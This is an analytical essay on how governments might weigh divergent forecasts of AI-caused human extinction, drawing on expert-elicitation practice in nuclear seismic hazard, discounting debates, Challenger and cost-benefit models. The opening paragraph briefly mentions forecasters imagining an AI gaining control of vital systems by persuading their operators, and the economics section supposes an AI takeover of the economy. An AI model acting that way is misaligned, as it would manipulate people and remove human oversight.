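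The reasons behind the estimates matter at least as much. People with low estimates mostly expect slow change, government action after smaller disasters, and survivors in remote places. Some of the tournament's forecasters also expected an advanced AI to look for resources in space, where it would have less reason to compete with people. People with high estimates expect AI to overtake humans quickly, and point to the species that humans wiped out. Some thought an AI might gain control of vital systems by persuading the people who run them.

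Harford describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether laptops and games consoles would provide it. A perfectly accurate forecast wouldn't have prevented that mistake. Likewise, an official who knew that the risk was exactly 1% would still have to decide whether to spend money on making AI safer or on detecting engineered diseases.

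These reasons explain why someone would choose a low or a high number, but not why it should be 0.38% rather than 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament's explanations and found few quantitative models, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed. In *We're all going to die*, a political scientist who publishes as hegemon accepts percentages for such risks if everyone understands them as degrees of confidence, not lottery odds. That distinction is easier to remember when reading an interval with its reasons than a pooled figure with two decimal places.

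### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability can't show how much the forecaster knows. Someone who has studied AI for years and someone who has barely thought about it could both say 3%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to tell these two cases apart.

Andrew Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star among six sides, so your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, or 17%. As many as four sides could have stars, counting the three you haven't seen, so the Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. If you assume that the unseen sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

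In this method, which statisticians call Dempster–Shafer theory, each person divides 100% between three quantities. C is their certainty that the event will happen, N is their certainty that it won't, and I is their ignorance. Lohn calls [C, N, I] a confidence triplet, and for the die it is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Lohn converts a triplet to a probability by ignoring the ignorance:

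probability = C / (C + N)

That is also a choice. Someone who assumed half the unseen sides had stars would put the chance of a star at 42%, not 33%.

The method can reveal disagreements that probabilities don't show. Suppose the superforecasters' triplet were [0.19%, 49.81%, 50%] and the experts' were [0.19%, 6.14%, 93.67%]. The formula would turn these into 0.38% and 3%, the groups' actual medians. Both groups would have the same Belief in extinction and would differ only in how much evidence they had against it. An official would want to ask the superforecasters what that evidence was, and further debate about how AI might kill everyone would be irrelevant. These triplets are invented, because nobody asked the tournament's participants for theirs.

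### Combining triplets

Lohn illustrates the combination of evidence with two witnesses to a murder. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one murderer, they can't both be reliable. Assuming that their reliability is independent, there are four cases:

- Only Mrs Peacock is reliable (80% × 25% = 20%), so Mustard did it.
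- Only Miss Scarlett is reliable (20% × 75% = 15%), so Plum did it.
- Neither is reliable (20% × 25% = 5%), so the jury learns nothing.
- Both are reliable (80% × 75% = 60%), which is impossible.

Dempster's rule discards the impossible 60% and scales up the rest until it totals 100%. Belief in Mustard's guilt becomes 20/40, or 50%. Yager's rule moves the 60% to ignorance, so Belief in Mustard's guilt stays at 20%.

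To apply the rules to AI extinction, we can start by assuming that neither group has any ignorance. The superforecasters' triplet is then [0.38%, 99.62%, 0] and the experts' is [3%, 97%, 0].

| Superforecasters | Experts | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (0.38%) | Extinction (3%) | 0.011% | Agreement on extinction |
| Extinction (0.38%) | No extinction (97%) | 0.37% | Conflict |
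| No extinction (99.62%) | Extinction (3%) | 2.99% | Conflict |
| No extinction (99.62%) | No extinction (97%) | 96.63% | Agreement on no extinction |

The conflict adds up to 3.36%. Dempster's rule discards it and divides 0.0114% by the remaining 96.64%, which gives 0.012%. Because no ignorance is left, the Belief and the Plausibility are both 0.012%. That is about 1/32 of the superforecasters' estimate and 1/250 of the experts'.

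The result is so low because Dempster's rule treats the groups as independent sources. The superforecasters are 99.62% certain that AI won't cause extinction and the experts are 97% certain, so the rule counts each group's estimate as confirming the other's. The calculation is the same as multiplying the groups' odds on the assumption that both started from 50%, and it also counts their shared evidence twice.

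Yager's rule treats the 3.36% of conflict as ignorance, giving a Belief of 0.011% and a Plausibility of 3.4%. The Belief is just the chance that two independent events with probabilities of 0.38% and 3% both happen, and the Plausibility is the chance that at least one does. The interval between them contains both groups' estimates, which makes it look more sensible than Dempster's answer. But if both groups had estimated 3%, the calculation would still have produced some conflict, and Yager's rule would have given an interval from 0.09% to 5.9%. Dempster's rule doesn't preserve unanimous estimates either, since it would have given about 0.1%.

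### Adding some ignorance

Claiming no ignorance about AI extinction is plainly unrealistic. Lohn suggests that an analyst could treat an expert as only partly reliable, multiply C and N by that reliability, and assign the rest to ignorance. At 30% reliability, the superforecasters' triplet becomes [0.11%, 29.89%, 70%] and the experts' becomes [0.9%, 29.1%, 70%]. The evidence for extinction then includes cases where one group has evidence and the other is ignorant:

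combined C = C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂

This comes to 0.71%. The same calculation for N gives 49.99%, and ignorance is 49%. Conflict is only 0.3%, so it hardly matters which rule the analyst uses.

The table compares several assumptions. In the last row, the assumption is that each group's estimate is its degree of certainty in extinction and the remaining probability is ignorance, as if neither group had any evidence that humanity would survive.

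| Assumption | Belief, Dempster | Plausibility, Dempster | Belief, Yager | Plausibility, Yager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | 0.012% | 0.012% | 0.011% | 3.4% |
| Each group 90% reliable | 0.32% | 1.4% | 0.31% | 4.0% |
| Each group 30% reliable | 0.71% | 49.9% | 0.71% | 50.0% |
| No evidence against extinction | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4% | 100% |

Changing reliability from 100% to 90% raises Dempster's Belief 27-fold. Across the table, Plausibility ranges from almost zero to certainty while the groups' stated probabilities stay the same. The result therefore depends mainly on reliability, which the analyst has to invent unless someone asks the forecasters.

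Lohn recommends another calculation for people who have interpreted the same evidence differently, which is closer to what happened in the tournament. It applies geometric pooling to the three parts of the triplets. With 30% reliability, it gives a Belief of 0.32% and a Plausibility of about 70%. Lohn's formula converts these to a probability of 1.07%, exactly the same as the ordinary geometric pool. The calculation adds only the 70% ignorance, which the analyst set by choosing 30% reliability.

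Lohn acknowledges that the method's rules give different answers, that none is right for every case, and that some of the results are paradoxical. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. Dempster's rule discards the diagnoses on which they conflict and assigns the tumour a probability of 100%, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

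Forecasters have also had much less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities. Lohn thinks people might still find it easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of the expert's claim, as jurors sometimes do with witnesses. He mainly aims to make communication clearer rather than to improve accuracy.

High Plausibility could mislead people. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to stronger policies. But any event that nobody has good evidence against will have high Plausibility, including some that hardly anyone worries about. A minister who hears that extinction is 50% plausible may mistake that for a 50% chance.

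In their climate guidance, Morgan and colleagues are wary of all such measures of uncertainty about a probability. They argue that these measures usually come from imagining a "true" probability that experts are trying to find, when a probability is already a statement of uncertainty. They allow an exception when two people give the same probability but one knows much more than the other. They also describe a more concrete approach, asking experts what probability they expect to give after seeing five more years of evidence. A superforecaster who says 0.38% today but could imagine saying 5% by 2031 is in a very different position from one who expects to stay below 1%.

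Officials could adopt Lohn's practical proposal without doing any of the arithmetic. They would still ask for a probability, but would also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the event happening. The answers could show whether superforecasters have positive reasons to think humanity would survive advanced AI, or have only found the arguments for extinction unconvincing.

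## How have public bodies handled expert splits of this size before?

In 1989, two research teams published estimates of the earthquake risk at the same American nuclear power stations, and their average figures differed widely. Resolving the dispute took years and led to an unusually detailed official procedure for combining expert opinions. Economists have since had a related disagreement about how to value the distant future, and people at NASA were far more divided over the safety of the space shuttle.

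### Two studies of the same power stations

Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so scientists disagree about how often to expect them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the earthquake risk at all 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains, according to Sobel's 1994 report for the agency, *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*. At the NRC's suggestion, power companies paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) for an independent study of 56 of those sites.

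Both studies estimated how likely the ground at each site was to shake harder than a given level in any one year. Livermore questioned 11 experts about where and how often earthquakes happen, and another five about how shaking weakens with distance. EPRI put the first question to six teams of scientists but left the second to a few analysts, who weighted three models.

*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the Livermore and EPRI studies' mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, but their medians were much closer. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which also had nuclear sites to protect, looked into the reasons. According to DOE's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), Livermore's median at a typical site was 1.67 times EPRI's for shaking of 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration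 due to gravity. Leaving out expert 5, one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, reduced the ratio to 1.06.

Livermore's results were also much more spread out. DOE measured this by dividing the 85th percentile by the median. If the estimates followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that ratio also shows how far the mean was above the median:

s = ln(85th percentile / median) / 1.04

mean / median = exp(s² / 2)

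The last two rows of the table use these formulas, so they are rough.

| | EPRI | Livermore without expert 5 | Livermore with expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, relative to EPRI's | 1 | 1.06 | 1.67 |
| 85th percentile ÷ median | 3.5 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Mean ÷ median (calculated) | 2.1 | 6.1 | 15 |
| Mean, relative to EPRI's (calculated) | 1 | 3.1 | 12 |

On these figures, including expert 5 raised Livermore's median by a little under 60% but almost quadrupled its mean. Budnitz and colleagues warn that one very high estimate can dominate an equally weighted average and produce a result that even the outlying expert doesn't think is representative.

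One draft of DOE's guidelines left out expert 5, and a later one put the expert back in. A reviewer quoted by DOE objected that including the expert raised the peak shaking figure by 25% to 40%.

### Asking the experts again

Expert 5 explains only part of the difference. Livermore's mean is still three times EPRI's without that expert, and much of the excess came from how Livermore asked its questions.

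Seismologists describe how often earthquakes of different sizes happen with the equation

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

where N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more, and a and b are constants for each region. In the 1980s Livermore sent the experts questionnaires asking for a, b and the uncertainty in each. Small errors in b make an enormous difference for large earthquakes. Suppose an expert's best guess for b is 0.9, but it could be 0.7. If a stays the same, the lower value makes earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more about six times as common, and those of magnitude 7 or more 25 times as common. An expert who compared the first result with the records might realise that a had to fall too, but separate ranges for a and b allow the combination.

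In 1992 Livermore began interviewing the experts again. It showed them the earthquake records and asked directly how many earthquakes to expect at two magnitudes. Sobel reports that the experts' preferred values hardly changed but their uncertainty fell sharply. That alone cut the mean risk at 0.2g about fivefold. New answers on ground motion cut it by up to another factor of ten, depending on the site. The total reduction was between 5- and 30-fold.

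An average of individual estimates of AI extinction risk could be just as sensitive to a few people's upper ranges, even if nobody's best guess changed.

### How the regulator used both studies

The NRC started to use the results before anyone had explained the difference. In 1992 it proposed that the annual chance of shaking stronger than a new power station was designed for must be lower than the median for stations already operating. Its draft guidance gave different targets for the two studies, such as 1 in 10,000 a year for Livermore's results and 3 in 100,000 for EPRI's. If one study's estimates were all three times too high, its target would be too, so the station would still pass or fail correctly.

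A government could compare AI with nuclear war or pandemics in the same way, using one group's figures at a time. This would show whether both groups rank AI first, but not whether the risk is acceptable.

Keaton (1993), in *Comments by the Association of Engineering Geologists*, made a similar complaint about the NRC's test, which assumed that the public had accepted the risk from existing stations. The geologists also asked why the least cautious expert should count as much as the most cautious one, and feared that opponents of a power station would hire experts with more alarming opinions. They proposed designing for the largest credible earthquake instead, however unlikely. That rule works for buildings because engineers can strengthen them, but the worst credible outcome of AI is extinction itself, so the rule would give an official no guidance on how much to spend.

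The NRC went ahead with the approach. EPRI's *Program on Technology Innovation* (2005) notes that the agency's guide still based its earthquake requirements on results from 1989 and 1994.

### The committee's procedure

In 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. In their 1997 report (Budnitz et al.), its seven members concluded that disputes over seismic hazard estimates came more from how people ran the studies than from the science. The National Research Council reviewed the report and found that it had made substantial contributions to the field.

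The committee thought a study should estimate the range of views that the whole scientific community would hold if all its members had the same data and had discussed it together. One person or small team, called the integrator, is responsible for the result and has to defend it. The committee rejected "weak" integrators, who collect opinions and average them mechanically.

For the most contentious questions, the integrator also runs a panel. Experts may argue for a model they favour, but their main job is to evaluate all the models. The integrator makes them explain each other's arguments and finds out whether they disagree about data, theory or only the meaning of a question. Each expert then gives two sets of estimates, their own and those they would expect from the informed community. This lets an expert acknowledge, for example, that their estimate is lower than most without having to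 give it up.

Budnitz and colleagues tried parts of this in two workshops on ground motion. The experts disagreed about which single model to use, but when asked to weight all the models, they gave very similar weights. It may be easier to agree on a fair summary of a dispute than to resolve it. The AI tournament had participants guess each group's estimates, but no integrator asked them to agree on how to represent the wider community.

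The committee preferred equal weights, but only if the experts were equally credible, had roughly the same information and were a fair sample of the expert community. It gave the example of an expert on a five-person panel who was certain that a region could have the most destructive kind of earthquake. Equal weighting would give this opinion a weight of 1/5, but if only one expert in 100 would agree with it, 1/100 would represent the community better.

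Suppose four panellists put the risk of AI extinction at 0.38% and the fifth puts it at 50%. Weighting them equally gives 10.3%, while giving the fifth 1/100 of the total weight gives 0.88%. But an unpopular view can be right, and the committee would discount one only if the expert also failed to support it with data or good reasoning. An integrator of AI extinction estimates would have to judge mostly on reasoning, and the superforecasters and domain experts could not agree on whose reasoning was good.

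The procedure could also be biased downwards. The committee saw little need to adjust the weight of unusually low estimates, since they hardly affect an arithmetic mean. But if an integrator only reduces the weight of high estimates, the pooled risk can only fall. An integrator on AI should question the superforecasters who answered zero as closely as the experts who considered extinction nearly certain.

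### Two thousand economists and one discount rate

Economists use a discount rate to convert future costs into today's money. At 1% a year, £1 in 100 years is worth about 50 times as much today as at 5%, so the rate can determine whether a climate policy looks worthwhile. Martin Weitzman asked other economists what rate governments should use for climate projects, and received 2,160 answers ranging from −3% to 27%.

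Weitzman did not average the rates. For a cost H years away, he used each economist's rate rᵢ to calculate what £1 would be worth today, averaged those values, and worked out the single rate R that would give the same result:

exp(−H × R) = average of exp(−H × rᵢ)

Suppose one economist says the discount rate should be 3% and another says 5%. The first would value £1 million of damage in 100 years at about £49,800 today, and the second at £6,700. Weitzman's method averages these values to get £28,300, which implies a rate of 3.6%. Averaging the rates instead would give 4% and a value of £18,300. If the two had said 1% and 7%, the average rate would still be 4%, but Weitzman's method would give a rate of 1.7% and a value of £184,400.

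Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, point out that Weitzman's question was ambiguous. Some economists may have given an ethical view of how much future generations matter, while others may have been forecasting interest rates. If the answers express values, asking more people only measures the disagreement better. Weitzman's method is then defensible, though a majority vote, which would favour the median, is another option.

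If the answers are forecasts, more people can bring more information, and some of their errors should cancel out. For n independent and unbiased forecasters, the formula becomes approximately

R = average rate − σ² × H / (2n)

where σ is the typical size of a forecaster's error. Suppose 100 economists answer, half with 3% and half with 5%, so σ is about one percentage point. At 100 years, the forecasting formula gives 3.995%, almost the plain average. Weitzman's method still gives 3.6%, as it did with two people.

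Economists read the same research, so their errors aren't independent. Freeman and Groom therefore tested what would happen if the 2,160 answers contained only as much information as 12 independent ones. Even then, the cost of carbon emissions was three times as high under Weitzman's method as under the forecasting method.

Estimates of AI extinction risk are forecasts, because people will either die out or survive, whatever anyone's values are. More forecasters could therefore help, but only if they bring new information. Whether the risk is "too high" also depends on values. Two advisers might both put the risk at 1%, while one would accept 2% and the other no more than 0.1%. Pooling their forecasts would not resolve that disagreement, so officials should ask separately how much risk each adviser would accept.

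A later survey, *Discounting Disentangled*, asked experts separately about the parts of the discount rate, such as how much to care about the future for its own sake and how much investments would earn. More than three-quarters of the experts considered the median rate of 2% acceptable, although many had recommended a different rate. Nobody seems to have asked superforecasters and AI experts whether they would accept, say, 1% as a planning figure for extinction risk.

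### What the shuttle managers believed

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

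These claims could be checked against earlier flights. Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate for a mature rocket just below 1 in 100, but each shuttle used two, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA officials argued that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

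NASA deferred to its managers, who put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, when its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Over 100 flights with seven people on board, the engineers' estimate implies about seven deaths and the managers' implies 0.007, so using the managers' estimate made the expected benefit of any safety repair look 1,000 times smaller. Arithmetic pooling would have given a risk of about 1 in 200, half the engineers' estimate, and geometric pooling about 1 in 3,100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

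For the shuttle's main engines, the engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. Engineers at the manufacturer put the risk of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. Anyone who trusted the engineers over the managers would still have had to choose among estimates that differed by up to a factor of 200.

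*Challenger* is also famous because the lower estimate was wrong. At the nuclear sites, by contrast, Livermore's higher estimates fell when researchers checked them. The two cases therefore give no general reason to favour the higher or lower estimate of AI extinction risk.

Feynman checked the estimates against earlier shuttle flights, which was a better test than asking who was more worried. If the true risk was near 1 in 100, near-failures should have appeared within a reasonable number of flights, and they had. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the rocket boosters. Managers treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable, even though the seals weren't supposed to erode at all. An official could look for similar warnings in AI systems, but superforecasters and domain experts would first have to agree on what counts as a near-failure on the way to extinction.

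### Current official guidance

NRC guidance still builds on the committee's work, and US rules require a suitable analysis of the uncertainty in the earthquake a nuclear power station must withstand. NRC staff and applicants can choose among four levels of study. At level 1, an integrator reads the literature and makes an estimate. Level 2 adds conversations with experts, level 3 adds meetings between them, and level 4, the most expensive, uses a formal panel. The choice depends on how much the question matters, how contentious it is and how much money is available. AI extinction risk would qualify for a formal panel on the first two grounds.

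The European Food Safety Authority's guidance on expert elicitation offers several ways to combine opinions. Cooke's model weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Another method collects anonymous estimates over several rounds and averages them. In a third, experts discuss the evidence and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them, which is close to what the American committee wanted.

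Official bodies disagree about when to combine experts' estimates. The earthquake procedure combines even rival scientific models, because an engineer needs one set of figures for each site. The American climate guidance of 2009, like Keith, favours keeping estimates separate when they come from sharply divided schools of thought. A ministry preparing a risk register is closer to the engineer's position, while one deciding which AI research to fund has less need for a single figure.

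### What AI extinction lacks

The earthquake experts could check their answers against about 300 years of records, including 30 to 40 years of instrument readings. They also used the same basic equation, so Livermore could find out which inputs caused the problem and ask about them again. AI forecasters have no past extinctions to count and no agreed equation that turns an AI system's abilities into a probability of human deaths. A better interview might narrow their ranges, but nobody could check whether they had narrowed around the right number.

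The NRC could also use its answer to compare a proposed power station with those already operating, set a target and require a stronger design. No AI regulator has set a maximum acceptable probability of extinction, and there is no set of approved AI systems whose extinction risk could serve as a benchmark.

Earthquake risk also changes slowly. The committee hoped that a good study would remain valid for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. An equally expensive study of AI could be out of date before the integrator finished it.

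The hardest part of the procedure to copy may be its definition of the informed community. For earthquakes, that meant scientists who studied faults and ground motion, but for AI extinction it could mean AI researchers in general, safety specialists, or anyone who forecasts well and has studied the arguments. An integrator would have to decide who belongs before assigning weights.

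## When does the choice of number change the decision?

A finance ministry can ask whether a particular safety programme is worth its cost even without an official limit on acceptable extinction risk from AI. The answer depends on the programme's cost as well as the probability of extinction.

### A programme that removes one hundredth of the risk

In an ordinary cost-benefit test, a government should pay for a programme if

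p × r × V > C

where p is the probability of extinction, r is the share of that risk the programme removes, V is the value of what extinction would destroy and C is the cost. The programme breaks even when the probability is

p* = C / (r × V)

For V, American regulators would start from the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with values updated in March 2026) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

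At a rounded $13 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $4,420 trillion. The table shows the value of a programme that removes one hundredth of the risk.

| Estimate of AI extinction by 2100 | Worth at $13 million per life | Worth at $14.2 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | $168 billion | $183 billion |
| Geometric pool, 1.07% | $475 billion | $519 billion |
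| Arithmetic pool, 1.69% | $747 billion | $816 billion |
| Experts, 3% | $1.33 trillion | $1.45 trillion |

The programme passes on every estimate if it costs $100 billion and on none if it costs $2 trillion. At $600 billion, it passes on the experts' figure and the arithmetic pool but fails on the superforecasters' figure and the geometric pool. Two officials who gave the groups equal weight could reach opposite decisions at that cost because one averaged probabilities and the other averaged odds. Using the official $14.2 million doesn't change any of these results.

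The $600 billion programme breaks even if the probability of extinction is 1.36%. A weighted average of the two groups' estimates reaches that level if the experts get at least 37% of the weight. Clancy, who gives them a quarter, would reject the programme.

The same sums seem less extreme per person. On the experts' figure, the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 3,300, which is worth $3,900. On the superforecasters' figure, the reduction is about 1 in 26,000, which is worth $494. The $600 billion programme costs $1,765 per American, which falls between those two values.

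### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation gives a death in 2090 the same weight as a death today. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, US agencies have to test policies with annual discount rates of 3% and 7%. If extinction would come 30 years from now, a 3% rate divides the benefits by 2.4 and a 7% rate divides them by 7.6. Even at 3%, the $600 billion programme then fails on every estimate, and the $100 billion programme fails on the superforecasters'. Rising incomes would partly offset the discounting, because richer people pay more to avoid risks.

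Counting people in other countries has the opposite effect. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so valuing everyone's life equally would multiply the benefits by more than 20, and the $600 billion programme would pass easily even at 0.38%. A government that counts only its own citizens could still share the cost with other governments. Shulman and Thornley point out that some measures are too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition.

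If an official gives full weight to everyone who might ever live, the benefits of preventing extinction could grow without any obvious limit. Almost any probability above zero would then justify almost any expense, and the difference between 0.38% and 3% would stop mattering. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to concern for the distant future, but they think democratic governments can't act on that argument because voters wouldn't accept the sacrifices. They recommend that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and estimate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people who are already alive.

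The weakest input is probably r, the share of the risk removed. Nobody has measured it for any AI safety programme. If the programme has only a 50% chance of working, its expected benefit halves, and the $600 billion version passes only on the experts' estimate. An official who can't tell whether a programme would remove 0.1% or 10% of the risk is uncertain by a factor of 100, while the two groups' risk estimates differ by a factor of eight.

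The two groups may also disagree about r, the fraction of the risk that the programme would remove. Someone who expects advanced AI to defeat most safeguards will give a high probability of extinction and expect little from a safety programme. If the experts thought the programme would remove only a thousandth of the risk and the superforecasters thought it would remove a hundredth, it would be worth $133 billion by the experts' estimates and $168 billion by the superforecasters'.

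A policy's side effects can be good or bad. Better security at AI companies also prevents ordinary theft, while a rule that slows AI research may delay useful medicines. The side effects of large restrictions could easily outweigh their direct cost.

### Faster science and engineered viruses

Clancy uses an economic model of engineered pandemics to work out whether governments and philanthropists should try to speed up science. In Clancy's preferred version, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science may also let terrorists design very deadly viruses sooner.

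Clancy calculates from the tournament's forecasts that annual deaths after that day would be about 20 times as high on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. If extinction is impossible, faster science is still worthwhile under both estimates, because both are far below the break-even point, at which the new dangers would kill about 0.15% of people a year.

The experts' annual estimate of extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters', so the choice between them can reverse the decision on whether to speed up science. In one version of the model, someone who accepts the experts' estimate should oppose faster science if they think humanity's long-run future is worth more than 100 years of current social welfare. With the superforecasters' estimate, that threshold would be far higher, at around 14,000 years if it is inversely proportional to the risk.

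A person who values the future at 50 years of current welfare should therefore speed up science whichever group's estimate they use, and one who values it at a million years should not speed it up under either estimate. The choice of group matters to people between the thresholds. They include anyone who cares about the next few centuries, as many people would probably say they do.

Clancy also discusses the argument that if richer societies spend much more on safety, faster growth might get humanity through a dangerous period sooner and lower the total risk. A policy that slows growth would then have a negative r in the break-even formula, so a higher estimate of extinction risk would count against it.

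### How much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) looks for the best level of spending instead of testing a single programme. In the model, people spend part of their income on safety for ten years, and then AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The baseline assumes that the risk is 1%, that half of it can't be removed at any price, and that spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the rest. Jones values each life at $10 million and gives future generations no weight.

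The recommended spending on reducing the risk depends heavily on how large the risk is. It is zero if the risk is 0.1%, 8.3% of GDP a year at 0.5%, 15.8% at 1% and 23.2% at 2%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with risks between zero and 2% and a range of other assumptions. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

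Jones's baseline model assumes the risk occurs within a decade, so the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% by 2100 don't fit it directly. The tournament's estimates for 2050 are closer to a version of the model in which the danger lasts 20 years. In that version, the superforecasters' 0.03% would justify no spending to reduce the risk, while the experts' 1.1% would justify a little over 10% of GDP a year.

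However, these recommendations seem too high by Jones's valuation of life. Average GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each American roughly $134,000. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The equations appear to include only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years.

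With all ten years counted, even the first 1% of GDP a year would cost $8,500 per person and bring benefits of about $3,300. Spending would be worthwhile only if the risk over the decade were above roughly 2.5%. Jones's simpler opening calculation doesn't have this problem. It values the complete removal of a 1% risk at $100,000 per person, or very roughly 5% to 10% of income a year over one or two decades. But that is the most people should pay for a perfect programme, and Gilson (2026) reports that Jones doesn't claim to know the exact amount. Either way of counting the cost gives a threshold below which this kind of spending isn't worthwhile, and superforecasters' and domain experts' estimates could easily fall on opposite sides of it.

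Shulman and Thornley's conclusion depends much less on AI. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing under $400 billion, including up to $10 billion for AI safety. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is still more than the package would cost.

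Under their preferred assumptions (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The risk estimates come from Toby Ord, who puts existential risk over a century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade, so the cautious version of the package removes about a twentieth of it.

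If we replace Ord's 10% for AI with the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%, the total risk per decade falls to about 0.85% or 1.1%, although the tournament's definition of extinction is stricter than Ord's. If the package still removed the same share of the risk, its benefits on the most cautious assumptions would be about $300 billion or $390 billion, so it would fail the cost-benefit test with either estimate. On the preferred assumptions, it would pass by a wide margin with either. The choice between superforecasters and AI experts hardly matters because nuclear weapons and pandemics contribute most of the risk.

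### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Safety spending is only one of the decisions a government might face. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting if advanced AI could make everyone much richer. In their main comparison, AI takes over the economy's important decisions. Either it shares human goals and growth accelerates, or it doesn't and everyone dies immediately. The highest acceptable chance of the bad outcome is

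1 − (welfare without the takeover / welfare with a well-aligned takeover)

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income stops improving people's lives, which economists describe with a number, θ. The higher θ is, the less people gain from becoming richer. The table assumes that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and that people discount future welfare at 3% a year.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk |
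|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(The paper's text gives the third figure as 0.0028%, but its table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

The tournament's participants didn't estimate the chance of extinction after a takeover. The closest figures are their estimates assuming AGI by 2070, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. Both figures are far below the acceptable risk if θ is 1 and above it if θ is 1.5. A government would therefore gain more from working out how much people value extra wealth than from deciding which forecasters to believe.

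Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which have more support from studies of individual behaviour, and conclude that even a low probability of disaster justifies large investments in safety. But the 0.28% also depends on a less visible assumption, implied by their results, that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level (the point at which the model treats life as no better than death). With θ at 1.5, welfare has an upper limit, and people consuming that much have already reached 99.5% of it, so faster growth can add almost nothing.

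If people today consumed only 100 times the subsistence level, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 6%, well above the superforecasters' 1% and about equal to the experts' 6%. So the model doesn't give governments a reliable limit to compare with the estimates, but it shows why two economists could accept the same forecast and disagree about whether to build the technology.

### Policies for the whole range

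Some policies are cheap or useful enough to adopt on either group's estimate. Examples are monitoring the most powerful AI systems, requiring companies to report serious incidents, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. If such a programme cost $1 billion and removed one ten-thousandth of the extinction risk, it would be worth $1.7 billion on the superforecasters' figure and $13 billion on the experts'. It could also prevent smaller accidents, which both groups consider likely, and monitoring may improve later decisions.

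Protection against pandemics is another example. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect their proposed measures to cost. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the case for these measures doesn't depend on forecasting something unprecedented. The same defences would help if someone used AI to design a virus.

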